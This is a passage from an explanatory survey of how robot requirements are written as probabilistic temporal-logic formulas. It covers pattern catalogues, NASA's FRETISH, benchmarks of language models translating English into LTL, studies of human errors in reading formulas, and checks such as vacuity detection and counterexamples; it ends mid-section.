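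Their only test case is another coffee robot. Its sensor is perfect, and each move covers one unit with probability 0.8 and two units with probability 0.2. The property to check is that the robot has at most a 0.1 chance of ever becoming certain that it has reached the coffee. The algorithm finds after two steps that the property is false, because a robot that starts at 0, moves once and then senses becomes certain with probability 0.2.

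The probabilities in the next table follow from the robot's axioms. Liu and colleagues measured the running times on a machine with 8 GB of memory, for a plain version of the algorithm and for one that saves space by merging equivalent formulas.

| Steps | Highest probability of becoming certain | Plain version | Space-saving version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 s | 6 s |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.05 s | 42 s |
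| 4 | 0.84 | 0.5 s | 328 s |
| 5 | 0.84 | out of memory | out of memory |

At four steps, the space-saving version needs 132 table entries instead of 1,806, but it takes over 600 times as long. (The column labels in the published table are the other way round, which contradicts the authors' own description of the results.)

The probability never rises above 0.84, because in the other 16% of runs the robot jumps over the coffee and can't go back. The property "at most 0.9" is therefore true, but the algorithm could never confirm it. It can report only that a property is false or, after a number of rounds set by the user, that the answer is unknown. Without that limit it would run forever on every true property, because it searches for violations. Any violation shows up after finitely many steps, but going a finite number of steps without finding one doesn't prove that none will come. The algorithm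 also handles only upper bounds so far.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe approximate methods for POMDPs in general. One treats each possible belief as a state of an MDP, which has uncountably many states, and solves it only at a finite grid of sample beliefs. Others limit the policy's memory.

A computer can sometimes give exact answers if the robot regularly finds out where it is. *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which, with probability 1, the agent keeps returning to full knowledge of its state, as when a robot always ends up back at a dock it can recognise. For some of these POMDPs, an algorithm can correctly decide whether some policy achieves a goal with probability 1 by tracking only which states are possible, without their probabilities. The algorithm doesn't cover lower thresholds such as 0.95. The agent can also take very long to learn its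 state. In one of the paper's models, which has n + 2 states, it needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

### Choosing between "eventually" and a deadline

Anyone writing a property for a belief program has to decide whether to include a deadline. What a check with a deadline shows about the property without one depends on whether the property sets a minimum or a maximum probability. If the robot docks within seven attempts with probability at least 0.95, it also docks eventually with at least that probability, so a "yes" with the deadline means a "yes" without it. A "no" may only mean that the deadline was too short. For example, the original coffee robot has at most a 0.5 chance of becoming certain within two steps, but at most 0.75 if it has longer.

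A program that keeps the probability of something bad under a limit up to a deadline can still exceed that limit over a longer run. The docking robot falls with probability 0.03 on its first attempt, which satisfies a limit of 0.04, but its probability of ever falling is 0.048. A safety property with a deadline covers only the time before it, so the deadline should be no earlier than the next time someone checks or resets the robot.

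Some requirements have no equivalent after the change. For "always eventually docked", the nearest property with a deadline is one such as "back on the dock within 50 steps of leaving", which covers only a single outing. The ban on nested P also excludes Hansson and Jonsson's soft deadline for answering requests.

A deadline is usually the better choice for a belief program, since most robots have a battery or a shift that ends. It is harder to decide how much time one step should represent. An eight-hour shift has 28,800 steps if each lasts a second, which is far too many for a method that considers every sequence of actions, but only 16 if each step is a half-hour errand. However, a model with half-hour steps can't represent what goes wrong during an errand.

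## How does an English requirement become a probabilistic formula?

Requirements for robots are usually first written in English, by people who rarely know temporal logic. Mavridou and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect developers to write probabilistic formulas directly. Researchers have therefore built catalogues of ready-made formulas, restricted forms of English that software can translate, and, more recently, translators based on language models.

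### Ready-made patterns

A specification pattern is a formula with blanks in it, stored with a description of when to use it. An engineer finds the pattern that fits the requirement and fills in the blanks with atomic propositions. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published an influential catalogue of patterns in the late 1990s. One of them, "absence", forbids an event during some part of a run. Dwyer's patterns have no probabilities, but in 2008 Lars Grunske published eight that do. One of these, "probabilistic response", requires that whenever a trigger occurs, a response follows with at least a given probability. Hansson and Jonsson's soft deadline has this form.

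*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) catalogues 22 patterns of recurring mission requirements for mobile robots, drawn from 245 requirements in robotics papers. The patterns' formulas are mostly in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators such as "always" and "until" but no probabilities.

Their example is the sentence "the robot shall visit the kitchen and the office". It fits at least four of the patterns, which accept different runs:

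| Pattern | Kitchen, office | Office, kitchen | Office, kitchen, office | Kitchen, hall, kitchen, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit (any order) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sequenced Visit (the office at some point after the kitchen) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ordered Visit (also, no office before the kitchen) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Strict Ordered Visit (also, the kitchen only once before the office) | yes | no | no | no |

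Suppose the owner wants the robot to stay out of the office until it has been to the kitchen. An expert might write the formula for Sequenced Visit, F (kitchen ∧ F office), and overlook that it accepts a robot that goes to the office first and then again later. The same form was safe for the mail robot's two letters, because the robot drops each letter only once. For rooms, the formula needs the extra condition in Ordered Visit:

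F (kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen)

To add a probability, we can put the whole formula inside a P operator, which gives a PCTL\* formula:

P≥0.9 [ F (kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen) ]

If the robot always visits the kitchen and then the office, but cuts through the office on its way to the kitchen in 30% of runs, this formula is false because the probability is 0.7. With Sequenced Visit inside the P operator, the probability would be 1 and the formula would be true.

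Menghi and colleagues checked each pattern by separately describing the runs it should accept in another notation. An algorithm then compared the two descriptions. They report that the patterns can produce 1,154 of 1,251 existing formal specifications, or 92%. Most of the 441 English requirements they examined were ambiguous, so an engineer would still have had to choose between patterns.

The 2019 catalogue does not cover quantities such as time, energy and the chance of failure. *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2024) adds 22 patterns for these, called QUARTET. Its running example is a pair of robots that clean and guard an electronics shop at night. The robots should finish recording the stock as quickly as possible and never recharge at the same time. An engineer describes such a mission in a small language built from the patterns. Software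 then translates the description into a version of PCTL with rewards, which PRISM can check.

QUARTET's headline figures, over 95% of requirements expressed and 75% of those translated automatically, come from a test set of 21 requirements from recent research papers. The patterns could express 20 of them, and the software could translate 15 of those 20. So 15 of the 21, or 71%, became formulas, and only after a person had rewritten the English in the pattern language. With a sample this small, one more requirement that the patterns couldn't express would have lowered the 95% to 90%.

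These percentages measure coverage, which is whether the catalogue contains a suitable pattern. They don't measure how often engineers pick the right one.

### NASA's structured English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets engineers write requirements in a restricted English called FRETISH, which it translates into formulas. Mavridou and colleagues extended FRETISH to probabilities in 2025. A FRETISH sentence has up to seven fields. Their main example, requirement P-006, comes from an aerospace company's system for autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing. It concerns a component that combines readings from several sensors and must detect anything on the runway that shouldn't be there.

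| Field | What it settles | P-006 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | During which mode the requirement applies | in auto_takeoff mode |
| Condition | What triggers it | whenever incursion |
| Component | Which part of the system must comply | SensorSelection |
| Shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement | shall |
| Probability | How likely the timed response must be | with probability > 0.99 |
| Timing | When the response is due | at the next timepoint |
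| Response | What must be true | satisfy incursionDetected |

Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. If the engineer leaves out the scope, the requirement applies to the whole run. FRET's default timing is "eventually".

Under that default, "Robot shall with probability >= 0.95 satisfy docked" only requires the docking robot to dock eventually with that probability. The original robot meets this requirement, but it fails if "within 3 ticks" is added before "satisfy". FRETISH gives each sentence one exact meaning, but the engineer can still write a sentence that doesn't mean what the owner intended.

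The older FRET had eight options for scope, two for condition and ten for timing, which gave 160 templates. The extension adds a third kind of condition, which adds 8 × 10 = 80 templates. Mavridou and colleagues count another 320 for requirements with probabilities, for a total of 560.

The new kind of condition uses the word "whenever", which triggers the requirement at every step at which the condition holds. The older word, "upon", triggers it only at the moment the condition becomes true. If an object stays on the runway for 20 steps, "upon" triggers one check and "whenever" triggers 20.

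### Translating P-006

FRET builds the formula from the fields, one at a time. With shorter names for the propositions, the steps for P-006 are:

1. **Timing.** "At the next timepoint" becomes X detected.
2. **End of the scope.** The software adds a condition about the last step of take-off mode, which gives (X detected) ∧ ¬last. Here "last" stands for takeoff ∧ X ¬takeoff, meaning that the mode is on now and off at the next step.
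3. **Probability.** This goes inside a P operator: P>0.99 [ (X detected) ∧ ¬last ].
4. **Condition.** "Whenever incursion" puts an "always" and an implication in front: G ( incursion → P>0.99 [ … ] ).
5. **Scope.** The software restricts the result to the stretches of the run that are in take-off mode. The temporal operators look only forward, so it has to recognise the start of a stretch one step early, as ¬takeoff ∧ X takeoff. It adds a separate clause for runs that begin in take-off mode.
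6. **Outer operator.** Everything goes inside P≥1 [ … ].

Without the parts that mark where the mode starts and ends, the result is

P≥1 [ G ( takeoff ∧ incursion → P>0.99 [ X detected ] ) ]

The full formula is several times as long, and few engineers would get it right by hand.

A mistake in such a formula is easy to miss, as Step 2 shows. Mavridou and colleagues explain it as requiring detection at the next step unless take-off mode is about to end. But their formula uses "and", so it is false whenever the mode is about to end. If the mode has a 2% chance of ending at each step, the part inside the inner P has a probability of only 0.98 even with a perfect detector, and the requirement fails. The formula (X detected) ∨ last would match the explanation.

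Requirements without a scope are much simpler. P-017 allows the detector ten time units and translates to

P≥1 [ G ( incursion → P>0.9999 [ F≤10 detected ] ) ]

which has the same form as Hansson and Jonsson's soft deadline. FRET has no operator for belief, so "the robot is certain that it has docked" would have to be an atomic proposition.

The English version of another requirement, P-012, sets the required detection probability at greater than "0.99%". Read literally, the requirement would be met by a detector that misses 99% of incursions. The FRETISH version uses 0.9999, so whoever rewrote the sentence evidently noticed a mistake that a literal translation would have kept.

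### Where the probability bound goes

"Whenever there is a hazard, the alarm sounds within five steps, with probability at least 0.99" can mean two things. The bound can apply to the whole sentence:

P≥0.99 [ G ( hazard → F≤5 alarm ) ]

This says that at least 99% of runs contain no unanswered hazard. Or the bound can apply only to the response:

P≥1 [ G ( hazard → P≥0.99 [ F≤5 alarm ] ) ]

This says that after each hazard, the alarm sounds in time with probability at least 0.99.

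Suppose one system has hazards in 0.5% of runs and a broken alarm that never sounds. In a second system, every run has 100 hazards, and the alarm sounds in time for each with probability 0.995, independently of the others.

| | Rare hazards, broken alarm | 100 hazards a run, good alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the whole sentence | 0.995, so true | 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61, so false |
| Bound on the response | 0, so false | 0.995, so true |

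The broken alarm satisfies the bound on the whole sentence because 99.5% of runs have no hazard for it to miss. This vacuous satisfaction is one reason Mavridou and colleagues give for not putting FRET's probability field at the start of the sentence. They also considered putting it just before the response, but P would then apply to a fact about the current state, whose probability is always 0 or 1. They chose to put it just before the timing, so that the bound covers the timing and the response but not the trigger.

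This is the better choice for judging an alarm, but it doesn't limit how many runs have an unanswered hazard. The good alarm misses at least one hazard in 39% of runs, while the system with the broken alarm has an unanswered hazard in only 0.5%. An owner who counts accidents per run would care about the bound on the whole sentence. To satisfy it with 100 hazards a run, an alarm would have to answer each hazard with probability 0.9999.

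When the bound applies to the whole sentence, the probability also depends on how long a run lasts. With 200 hazards, the good alarm's 0.61 falls to 0.37. If hazards kept occurring forever, the probability would fall to zero for any alarm with a fixed chance of failing, so this version needs a time limit.

An owner could reasonably ask for both properties. The one whose probability covers the whole sentence is hard to write in FRETISH, because the response field doesn't accept temporal operators. "Alarm shall with probability >= 0.99 always satisfy (hazard => sounding)" works if the alarm has to sound at the same step as the hazard, but it can't express the five-step limit. If the model contains no hazards, both properties are true whatever the alarm does.

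### Testing the translator on random Markov chains

With 560 templates, a mistake in the translation rules could affect many requirements. Mavridou and colleagues therefore built a program that generates small random Markov chains as test cases. It picks a number of steps, then the intervals during which the mode, trigger and stop condition hold. The response may hold on some branches and fail on others, and the transition probabilities are random. The chains have no loops except in their final states, so each has a finite number of paths.

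For each chain, a second program lists all the paths and works out whether the requirement should be true. It gets the requirement's meaning from the fields and doesn't use the formula. PRISM then evaluates the formula on the same chain, and the two answers should agree. The researchers generated over 7,000 chains and covered every template.

The tests found mistakes that the authors, who know formal logic well, had missed. In one, they had used the keyword "optional" instead of "weak" for a mode that may never end. The two versions look almost the same, but with "optional" the requirement applies only if the mode ends, so a system that stayed in take-off mode forever would not have to meet it.

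Random testing can't rule out further mistakes. The paper also includes a proof, but it shows only that the translation always finishes and produces a grammatical formula.

### How many requirements FRET can express

Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements and tried to write each of them in FRETISH:

| Source | Collected | Expressible |
|---|---|---|
| Grunske's collection, largely from transport and defence | 133 | 108 |
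| Papers that cite Grunske | 199 | 175 |
| A public benchmark for probabilistic verification tools | 38 | 30 |
| The aerospace company | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 391 | 334 (85%) |

Of the 57 failures, 49 involve time limits or nested temporal operators that the older FRET couldn't handle either. For example, one requires that a queue be unlikely to fill up "between 0.5 and 2 time units" from the start. The other eight combine several probability operators in ways that FRETISH doesn't support.

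The 85% applies only to requirements that PCTL\* can express, because the researchers left out those about rewards and long-run averages. QUARTET's 95% includes requirements about rewards but covers only robot missions, so the two figures don't show which approach is better.

Most of the 334 requirements are simple. A quarter have the form "with at least (or at most) this probability, this happens within this time", like the docking robot's requirement with a limit on attempts. Five templates account for 70% of the requirements, and only 43 of the 560 templates appear. A short catalogue like Grunske's would therefore cover much of what people publish. Real projects may need more variety, since modes appear in 7 of the company's 21 requirements but in only 7 of the 313 from the literature. The company's engineer found that surprising because control software has many modes.

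Most of the work in formalizing the company's 21 requirements was evidently in settling what they meant. FRET translates a sentence within milliseconds, but agreeing on the requirements took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, or nearly an hour and a half each, even though the company's representative was an expert in formal logic.

### Translation by language models

A language model accepts requirements in ordinary English, with no fields to fill in. The formula it produces can have valid syntax, so a tool can read it, but still have the wrong meaning.

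*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested translation into PDDL, a language that describes a planning problem by its starting state and its goal. The other studies in the table used LTL. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) took 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) used models small enough to run on a company's own computers. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) gave 15 requirements from real software projects to six models, five times each.

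| Study | Model and method | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o | 89.3% | 43.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o with stepwise decomposition | 100% | 88.4% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Mistral-7B with all of LTLGuard | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% | 68.5% |
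| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B with the best version of LTLGuard | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT 5.2, first attempt | over 99% (all six models together) | 83% |

The percentages for correct meaning come from different test sets, so we can't use them to rank the models. But valid syntax was more common than correct meaning in every study.

**Planning problems.** The best model in Zuo and colleagues' study, a version of Gemma 2 27B that they had trained on the task, got 34.2% right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for safe agents. One benchmark of 2024 models is limited evidence for such a broad claim, and the survey gives the lowest grade of certainty to seven of its nine main claims.

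A program turned each planning problem into a graph of objects and facts, added every fact that must hold whenever the goal is reached, and checked whether some renaming of the objects made the graph identical to the reference. Many failures occurred because the models labelled objects with types, which two of the three test domains don't use. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored the types. The figure therefore understates how often the models understood the task, although the files with these errors were still wrong.

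Newer models seem to have a milder form of the same problem. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, let a model make up to three attempts, revising its output until a parser, a planner and a second language model all accepted it. A planner can solve a problem that differs from the intended one, and they report that the output of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often passed these checks but matched the reference less consistently.

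Ma and colleagues found that when GPT-4o split the spacecraft requirements into parts, it identified 98.5% of the atomic propositions. It made most of its errors when combining them. For example, in one requirement, the output "will be set" to one of four values in a certain mode. GPT-4o's formula required this to happen immediately, but the engineers meant eventually.

In their method, the model first identifies the outermost layer of the sentence, such as "always" or "in this mode", then splits the rest into smaller parts until only atomic propositions remain. Fixed rules turn the resulting tree into a formula, so the syntax is always valid. With DeepSeek-V3 in place of GPT-4o, the method raised the share of correct formulas from 34.8% to 86.6%. When GPT-4o had to produce the whole tree at once instead of working in stages, only 58.9% of the formulas were correct.

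The reference formulas may also be wrong. One requirement sets an angle to the weighted average from two navigation modules "unless" the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. The reference formula uses "until", so a flight that used both modules to the end without regaining GPS would violate it, though the English allows such a flight. GPT-4o's version, which Ma and colleagues count as wrong, doesn't have this fault. The experts who set the standard can therefore misread a temporal operator too, though one questionable reference doesn't undermine the comparison between methods.

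Ma and colleagues also left out requirements with explicit timing, such as "within 5 seconds", because LTL has no convenient way to express them. Probabilistic requirements often include such deadlines, so the 88.4% may not apply to them.

**Forcing valid syntax.** LTLGuard blocks any next word that would break the grammar of LTL. It also looks up similar sentences with known translations and gives them to the model as examples. With the grammar in its prompt and invalid words blocked, Qwen2.5-14B produced valid syntax 97.1% of the time, but its share of correct formulas fell from 68.5% to 50.0%. Adding the examples raised that share again.

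The examples help more when they closely resemble the test sentences. On a set of 36 difficult sentences, LTLGuard got 75.0% right, but 15 of those sentences had the same structure as a stored example. When Andresel and colleagues removed the matching examples, the score fell to 50.0%, or 63.9% if they also accepted other plausible readings. One of the sentences was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", which could mean that a and b are both false or only that they aren't both true. LTLGuard used whichever reading the stored example had.

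LTLGuard also checks whether all the requirements can be true together. In one test, it mistranslated "no request shall be granted" as "there are no requests". The check flagged the error because another requirement said that some request would be made. The check can't catch a wrong formula that is compatible with the others.

Newcomb and Ochoa tested six newer models: GPT 5.2, GPT 5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. This is a good result for models given only two worked examples and no special training. But a specification needs all 15 formulas to be right, and even GPT 5.2 would get two or three wrong on average.

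Difficulty for people didn't predict difficulty for the models. All six models got every attempt right on one requirement that the researchers had rated hard. On a requirement they had rated medium, only 17% of attempts succeeded. It says that an operator may override an automatic mode manually except under two special conditions. A typical wrong answer, from GPT 5-mini, was

G ( (automatic ∧ ¬condition1 ∧ ¬condition2) → X override_permitted )

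This formula guarantees the override when neither condition holds, but it imposes no restriction when one does. A system that always permitted the override would satisfy the formula but violate the requirement.

### Asking again, or asking the user

One way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Newcomb and Ochoa measured how often two of a model's five formulas for the same requirement were identical, ignoring proposition names and some brackets. GPT 5.2 had the lowest agreement, 0.37, although it was the most accurate model. Some of its formulas looked different but were logically equivalent, so a better test would compare what the formulas mean.

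Even that wouldn't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. On the requirement about manual override, four of the six models were wrong in all five attempts.

Asking the person who wrote the requirement seems more promising. Andresel and colleagues cite results for nl2spec, a 2023 tool that shows which phrase of the sentence produced which part of the formula and lets the user correct each part. On the 36 difficult sentences, users' corrections raised its accuracy from 44.4% to 86.1% with OpenAI's Codex model and from 33.3% to 58.3% with GPT-3.5. Ma and colleagues display their trees as diagrams for the same purpose, and users corrected all 13 wrong formulas within ten minutes, though in practice an engineer would first have to find them among the 112.

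Another tool, LLMon, offers several interpretations of a requirement, along with runs on which they differ. For the docking robot, it could ask the user whether a run with four misses followed by a success is acceptable. A "yes" rules out a limit of three attempts. Questions like this can't settle where the probability bound goes, because no single run separates the two readings. For that, the user would need an example with numbers, like the one with the two alarms.

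### Probabilistic logics

All of these experiments used target languages without probabilities, as did the five studies of translation from English into temporal logic that Dantas and colleagues list. The closest evidence concerns CTL, the logic that PCTL extends. Newcomb and Ochoa report that NL2CTL, a small model trained for that task, reached 46.4% accuracy, while a general language model given a few examples reached only 2% in the same evaluation. Translation into PCTL allows more errors, since the model also has to choose the direction of the probability bound and decide whether that bound covers the whole sentence.

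A language model could instead write FRETISH, which FRET would then translate into a formula. Mavridou and colleagues say this two-step approach was significantly more accurate than direct translation in one of their projects, but they give no figures. They also cite a study in which intermediate steps improved correctness by 18% to 43%, though its title indicates it was about translating program code.

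The approach makes particular sense for probabilistic requirements. FRETISH has only one place for the probability, so the model couldn't put the bound on the whole sentence by accident. It would still have to choose between "upon" and "whenever" and set a time limit, but an engineer who doesn't know temporal logic could read those choices in the sentence and correct them.

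## How can anyone tell whether a specification says what was meant?

A model checker tests a program against the formula it is given, even if that formula is wrong. Suppose a mail robot is meant to drop each letter exactly once, but the formula also allows it to pick the letter up and drop it again. A robot that drops a letter twice can then pass. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues trace their research to a talk on robot planning that two of them attended. The speaker's introduction to temporal logic contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed it.

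An obvious safeguard is to have people read the formulas, and researchers often assume this works because every symbol has an exact meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic makes systems easier for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's authors.

### Can people judge a formula by reading it?

Siu and colleagues tested whether 62 adults could check specifications written in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical quantities and time intervals to the usual temporal operators. Each formula restricted how a team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants could answer that the formula was valid, meaning every plan it allowed would win, that it allowed a losing plan, or that no plan could satisfy it.

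Participants each judged 30 cases and got an average of 13.6 (45%) right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. The 13 who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

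A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. The 55 participants again judged whether a formula guaranteed a win, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". One group just read the formulas. A second had to draw three winning routes that satisfied the formula before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". A third did the same with software that rejected any route that broke the formula.

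The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not significant. Drawing routes, though, roughly doubled the time taken. The overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Guessing would have given 50%, so this result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%.

Finding three winning routes that satisfy a specification doesn't show that every such route wins. When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn routes that satisfied the formula. They understood the formula well enough to follow it, but didn't find a route that satisfied it and still lost. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught, which resembles what a model checker does when a property must hold under every policy.

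The follow-up found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the evidence for a bias towards approval comes mostly from the first study.

### Two mistakes in writing formulas

Greenman and colleagues studied a more basic skill, translation between English and LTL. They used a first group of 90 students to develop the questions, then tested three more groups over the next two years:

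| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues that used different questions, found that researchers at a symposium on temporal logic got 34% of their written formulas wrong. Students new to the subject got about two-thirds wrong.

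**A missing "always".** This was the most common mistake in the first study's written formulas. Suppose the requirement is "whenever the battery is low, the robot later docks", and someone writes

low → F docked

Without "always" in front, the condition applies only to the first state. If the robot starts with a full battery, "low" is false there and the formula is true of every run, even one where the battery later runs flat in the corridor. The author needed G (low → F docked).

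**An "eventually" that picks the wrong moment.** To say that the robot drops the letter exactly once, many people would write

F (drop ∧ X G ¬drop)

They mean that the robot drops the letter at some point and never again after that. But "eventually" can refer to any drop, including the last of several. A robot that drops the letter three times satisfies the formula at the third drop. The correct version rules out earlier drops:

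¬drop U (drop ∧ X G ¬drop)

If the robot drops the letter twice in 20% of runs, the correct formula has probability 0.8 and the wrong one has probability 1. The program should therefore fail a threshold of 0.95, but it would pass if checked against the wrong formula. Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this mistake on a question about a light, and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

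None of these studies tested formulas with probabilities, so they don't show how often people put a probability bound in the wrong place or forget to specify whether it must hold under every policy. PCTL is unlikely to be easier than LTL, since it requires these decisions as well as the ones about time, but that is an inference.

The error rates also don't estimate how many formulas in finished projects are wrong. The participants answered short questions about lights, trains and games, and had no model checker to test their formulas with. A checker might have exposed some mistakes, but Greenman and colleagues point out that it would miss a mistake that the system and the formula share.

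### Passing for the wrong reason

Some wrong formulas give themselves away when they pass. Suppose a mail robot must stop within two steps whenever a person steps in front of it, and the formula is

P≥0.95 [ G ( person → F≤2 stopped ) ]

In the model, a person steps in front of the robot once in 4% of runs and never in the others. The brakes work in time three times out of four, so the formula holds with probability 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.99 and passes.

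Vacuity detection replaces part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy, then checks it again. Replacing "F≤2 stopped" with "false" leaves G ¬person, which has probability 0.96. The property still passes, so it would pass even with no brakes. The broken alarm from the earlier example would also fail this test. Placing the bound where FRET does would reveal the bad brakes too.

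The check also catches the missing "always". If we replace "F docked" with "false" in "low → F docked", the formula is still true of a robot that starts with a full battery. The check doesn't catch the faulty formula for dropping a letter once, because every part of that formula affects the result.

Vacuous passes seem to be common early in a project. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. They studied hardware formulas without probabilities, so the rate for robots could be quite different.

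A vacuous pass can also be good news. "After a fall, the robot sounds an alarm" passes vacuously if the designers have added a lip to the platform so that the robot can no longer fall. Somebody therefore still has to review each vacuous pass.

Two related checks need no model. One looks for formulas that are true of every possible run, such as (F docked) ∨ (G ¬docked), and so require nothing. The other looks for requirements that already follow from the rest. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) cites an earlier framework for STL that combines both checks with vacuity detection.

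### What the specification leaves open

A specification may lack a necessary formula even if every formula in it is right. Coverage checking looks for such gaps by making small changes to the model and checking the properties again. If the results don't change, the specification doesn't restrict the part of the robot's behaviour that was changed.

Suppose the only property for the docking robot is P≥0.95 [ F≤7 docked ]. In the model, a docked robot stays docked. If we change the model so that the robot rolls off the platform one step after docking, the probability of docking within seven steps is still 0.9515 and the property still passes, so the specification evidently doesn't constrain what happens after docking. Adding P≥0.95 [ G ¬fallen ] closes this gap, because the same change lowers the probability of never falling from 0.952 to zero.

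For probabilistic properties, comparing the probabilities is better than comparing the true-or-false verdicts. A change that lowers a probability from 0.999 to 0.96 has a large effect on the robot, but the property "at least 0.95" holds both before and after.

Coverage checking can reveal only gaps that concern something in the model, so it would have missed the blocked fire door.

### Showing the author examples

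Another check is to change a formula on purpose and see whether its author notices. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching tool that changes formulas to match mistakes people are known to make, such as deleting an "always" or replacing it with "eventually". The tool discards versions that mean the same as the original. When a learner picks a wrong version, it shows a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other.

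The same method can test a formula in a specification. For the low-battery requirement, two traces are enough to distinguish the intended formula from three likely mistakes. In trace A, the battery starts full, then runs low, and the robot never docks. In trace B, the battery is low at the start and the robot docks one step later.

| Formula | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| G (low → F docked) | rejected | accepted |
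| low → F docked | accepted | accepted |
| F (low → F docked) | accepted | accepted |
| G (low → docked) | rejected | rejected |

An owner who doesn't know temporal logic can still judge that trace A is unacceptable and trace B is acceptable. Only the first formula is consistent with both judgments.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such questions to find the formula in the first place. Their program lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far. It then finds a trace that one of these formulas accepts and another rejects, and asks the user whether that trace is acceptable. In their example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery and make no other pickup in between. The program's current formula allowed the robot to pick up twice and then deliver. The user rejected that trace, which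 ruled out the formula. The program needed 16 answers to reach the right formula when given a hint in English that a delivery should follow each pickup, and 20 without the hint.

In the experiments, the program found all 36 formulas when it compared every remaining candidate. It needed fewer than seven questions on average after an initial ten traces, even with up to 5.1 million candidates. But the user was simulated and always answered correctly. The method permanently discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer eliminates the correct formula. If a person had an independent 5% chance of getting each answer wrong, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be only 44%.

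Judging whether a trace matches what one wants should be easier than working out everything a formula allows, but Roy and Huang didn't test this with people. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) offers some encouragement from practice. Its authors wrote formulas for dangerous traffic situations with a tool that generates examples of what a formula allows, and they found the tool useful even though they already knew logic.

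### Counterexamples to a probability

When a property without probabilities fails, a single bad trace usually shows why. A probabilistic property allows some bad traces, so a counterexample has to contain enough of them that their combined probability exceeds the limit.

The docking robot fails P≥0.95 [ F≤3 docked ]. The property allows bad traces with a total probability of at most 0.05, and the trace with three misses has probability 0.37³ ≈ 0.0507, so that trace alone is a counterexample. The owner can see from it that the robot runs out of attempts too often, which may be a reason to allow more attempts.

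With a limit of six attempts, the robot only just fails, and the counterexample is quite different. It must include all seven bad traces. Six of them end in a fall, one for each attempt, and the seventh is six misses in a row. Their total probability is 0.05006, of which falls account for 0.0475. Allowing more attempts would help very little, so an owner who wants a higher probability of success should make the robot less likely to fall off the edge of the platform.

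For an MDP, the counterexample also includes a policy, such as the coffee robot's policy of sensing forever. The designer can then decide whether the program should rule out that policy or whether the property was meant to hold for at least one policy, not all of them.

When a property passes, a tool can still show a witness, which is a trace that satisfies the formula. For the faulty formula about dropping a letter, a witness with three drops would reveal the mistake, but one with a single drop would look correct. The tool should therefore show several witnesses that differ as much as possible.

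### Can all the requirements hold at once?

Each requirement may be sensible on its own and still contradict another. Melani and colleagues give an example from a railway system, with time in steps:

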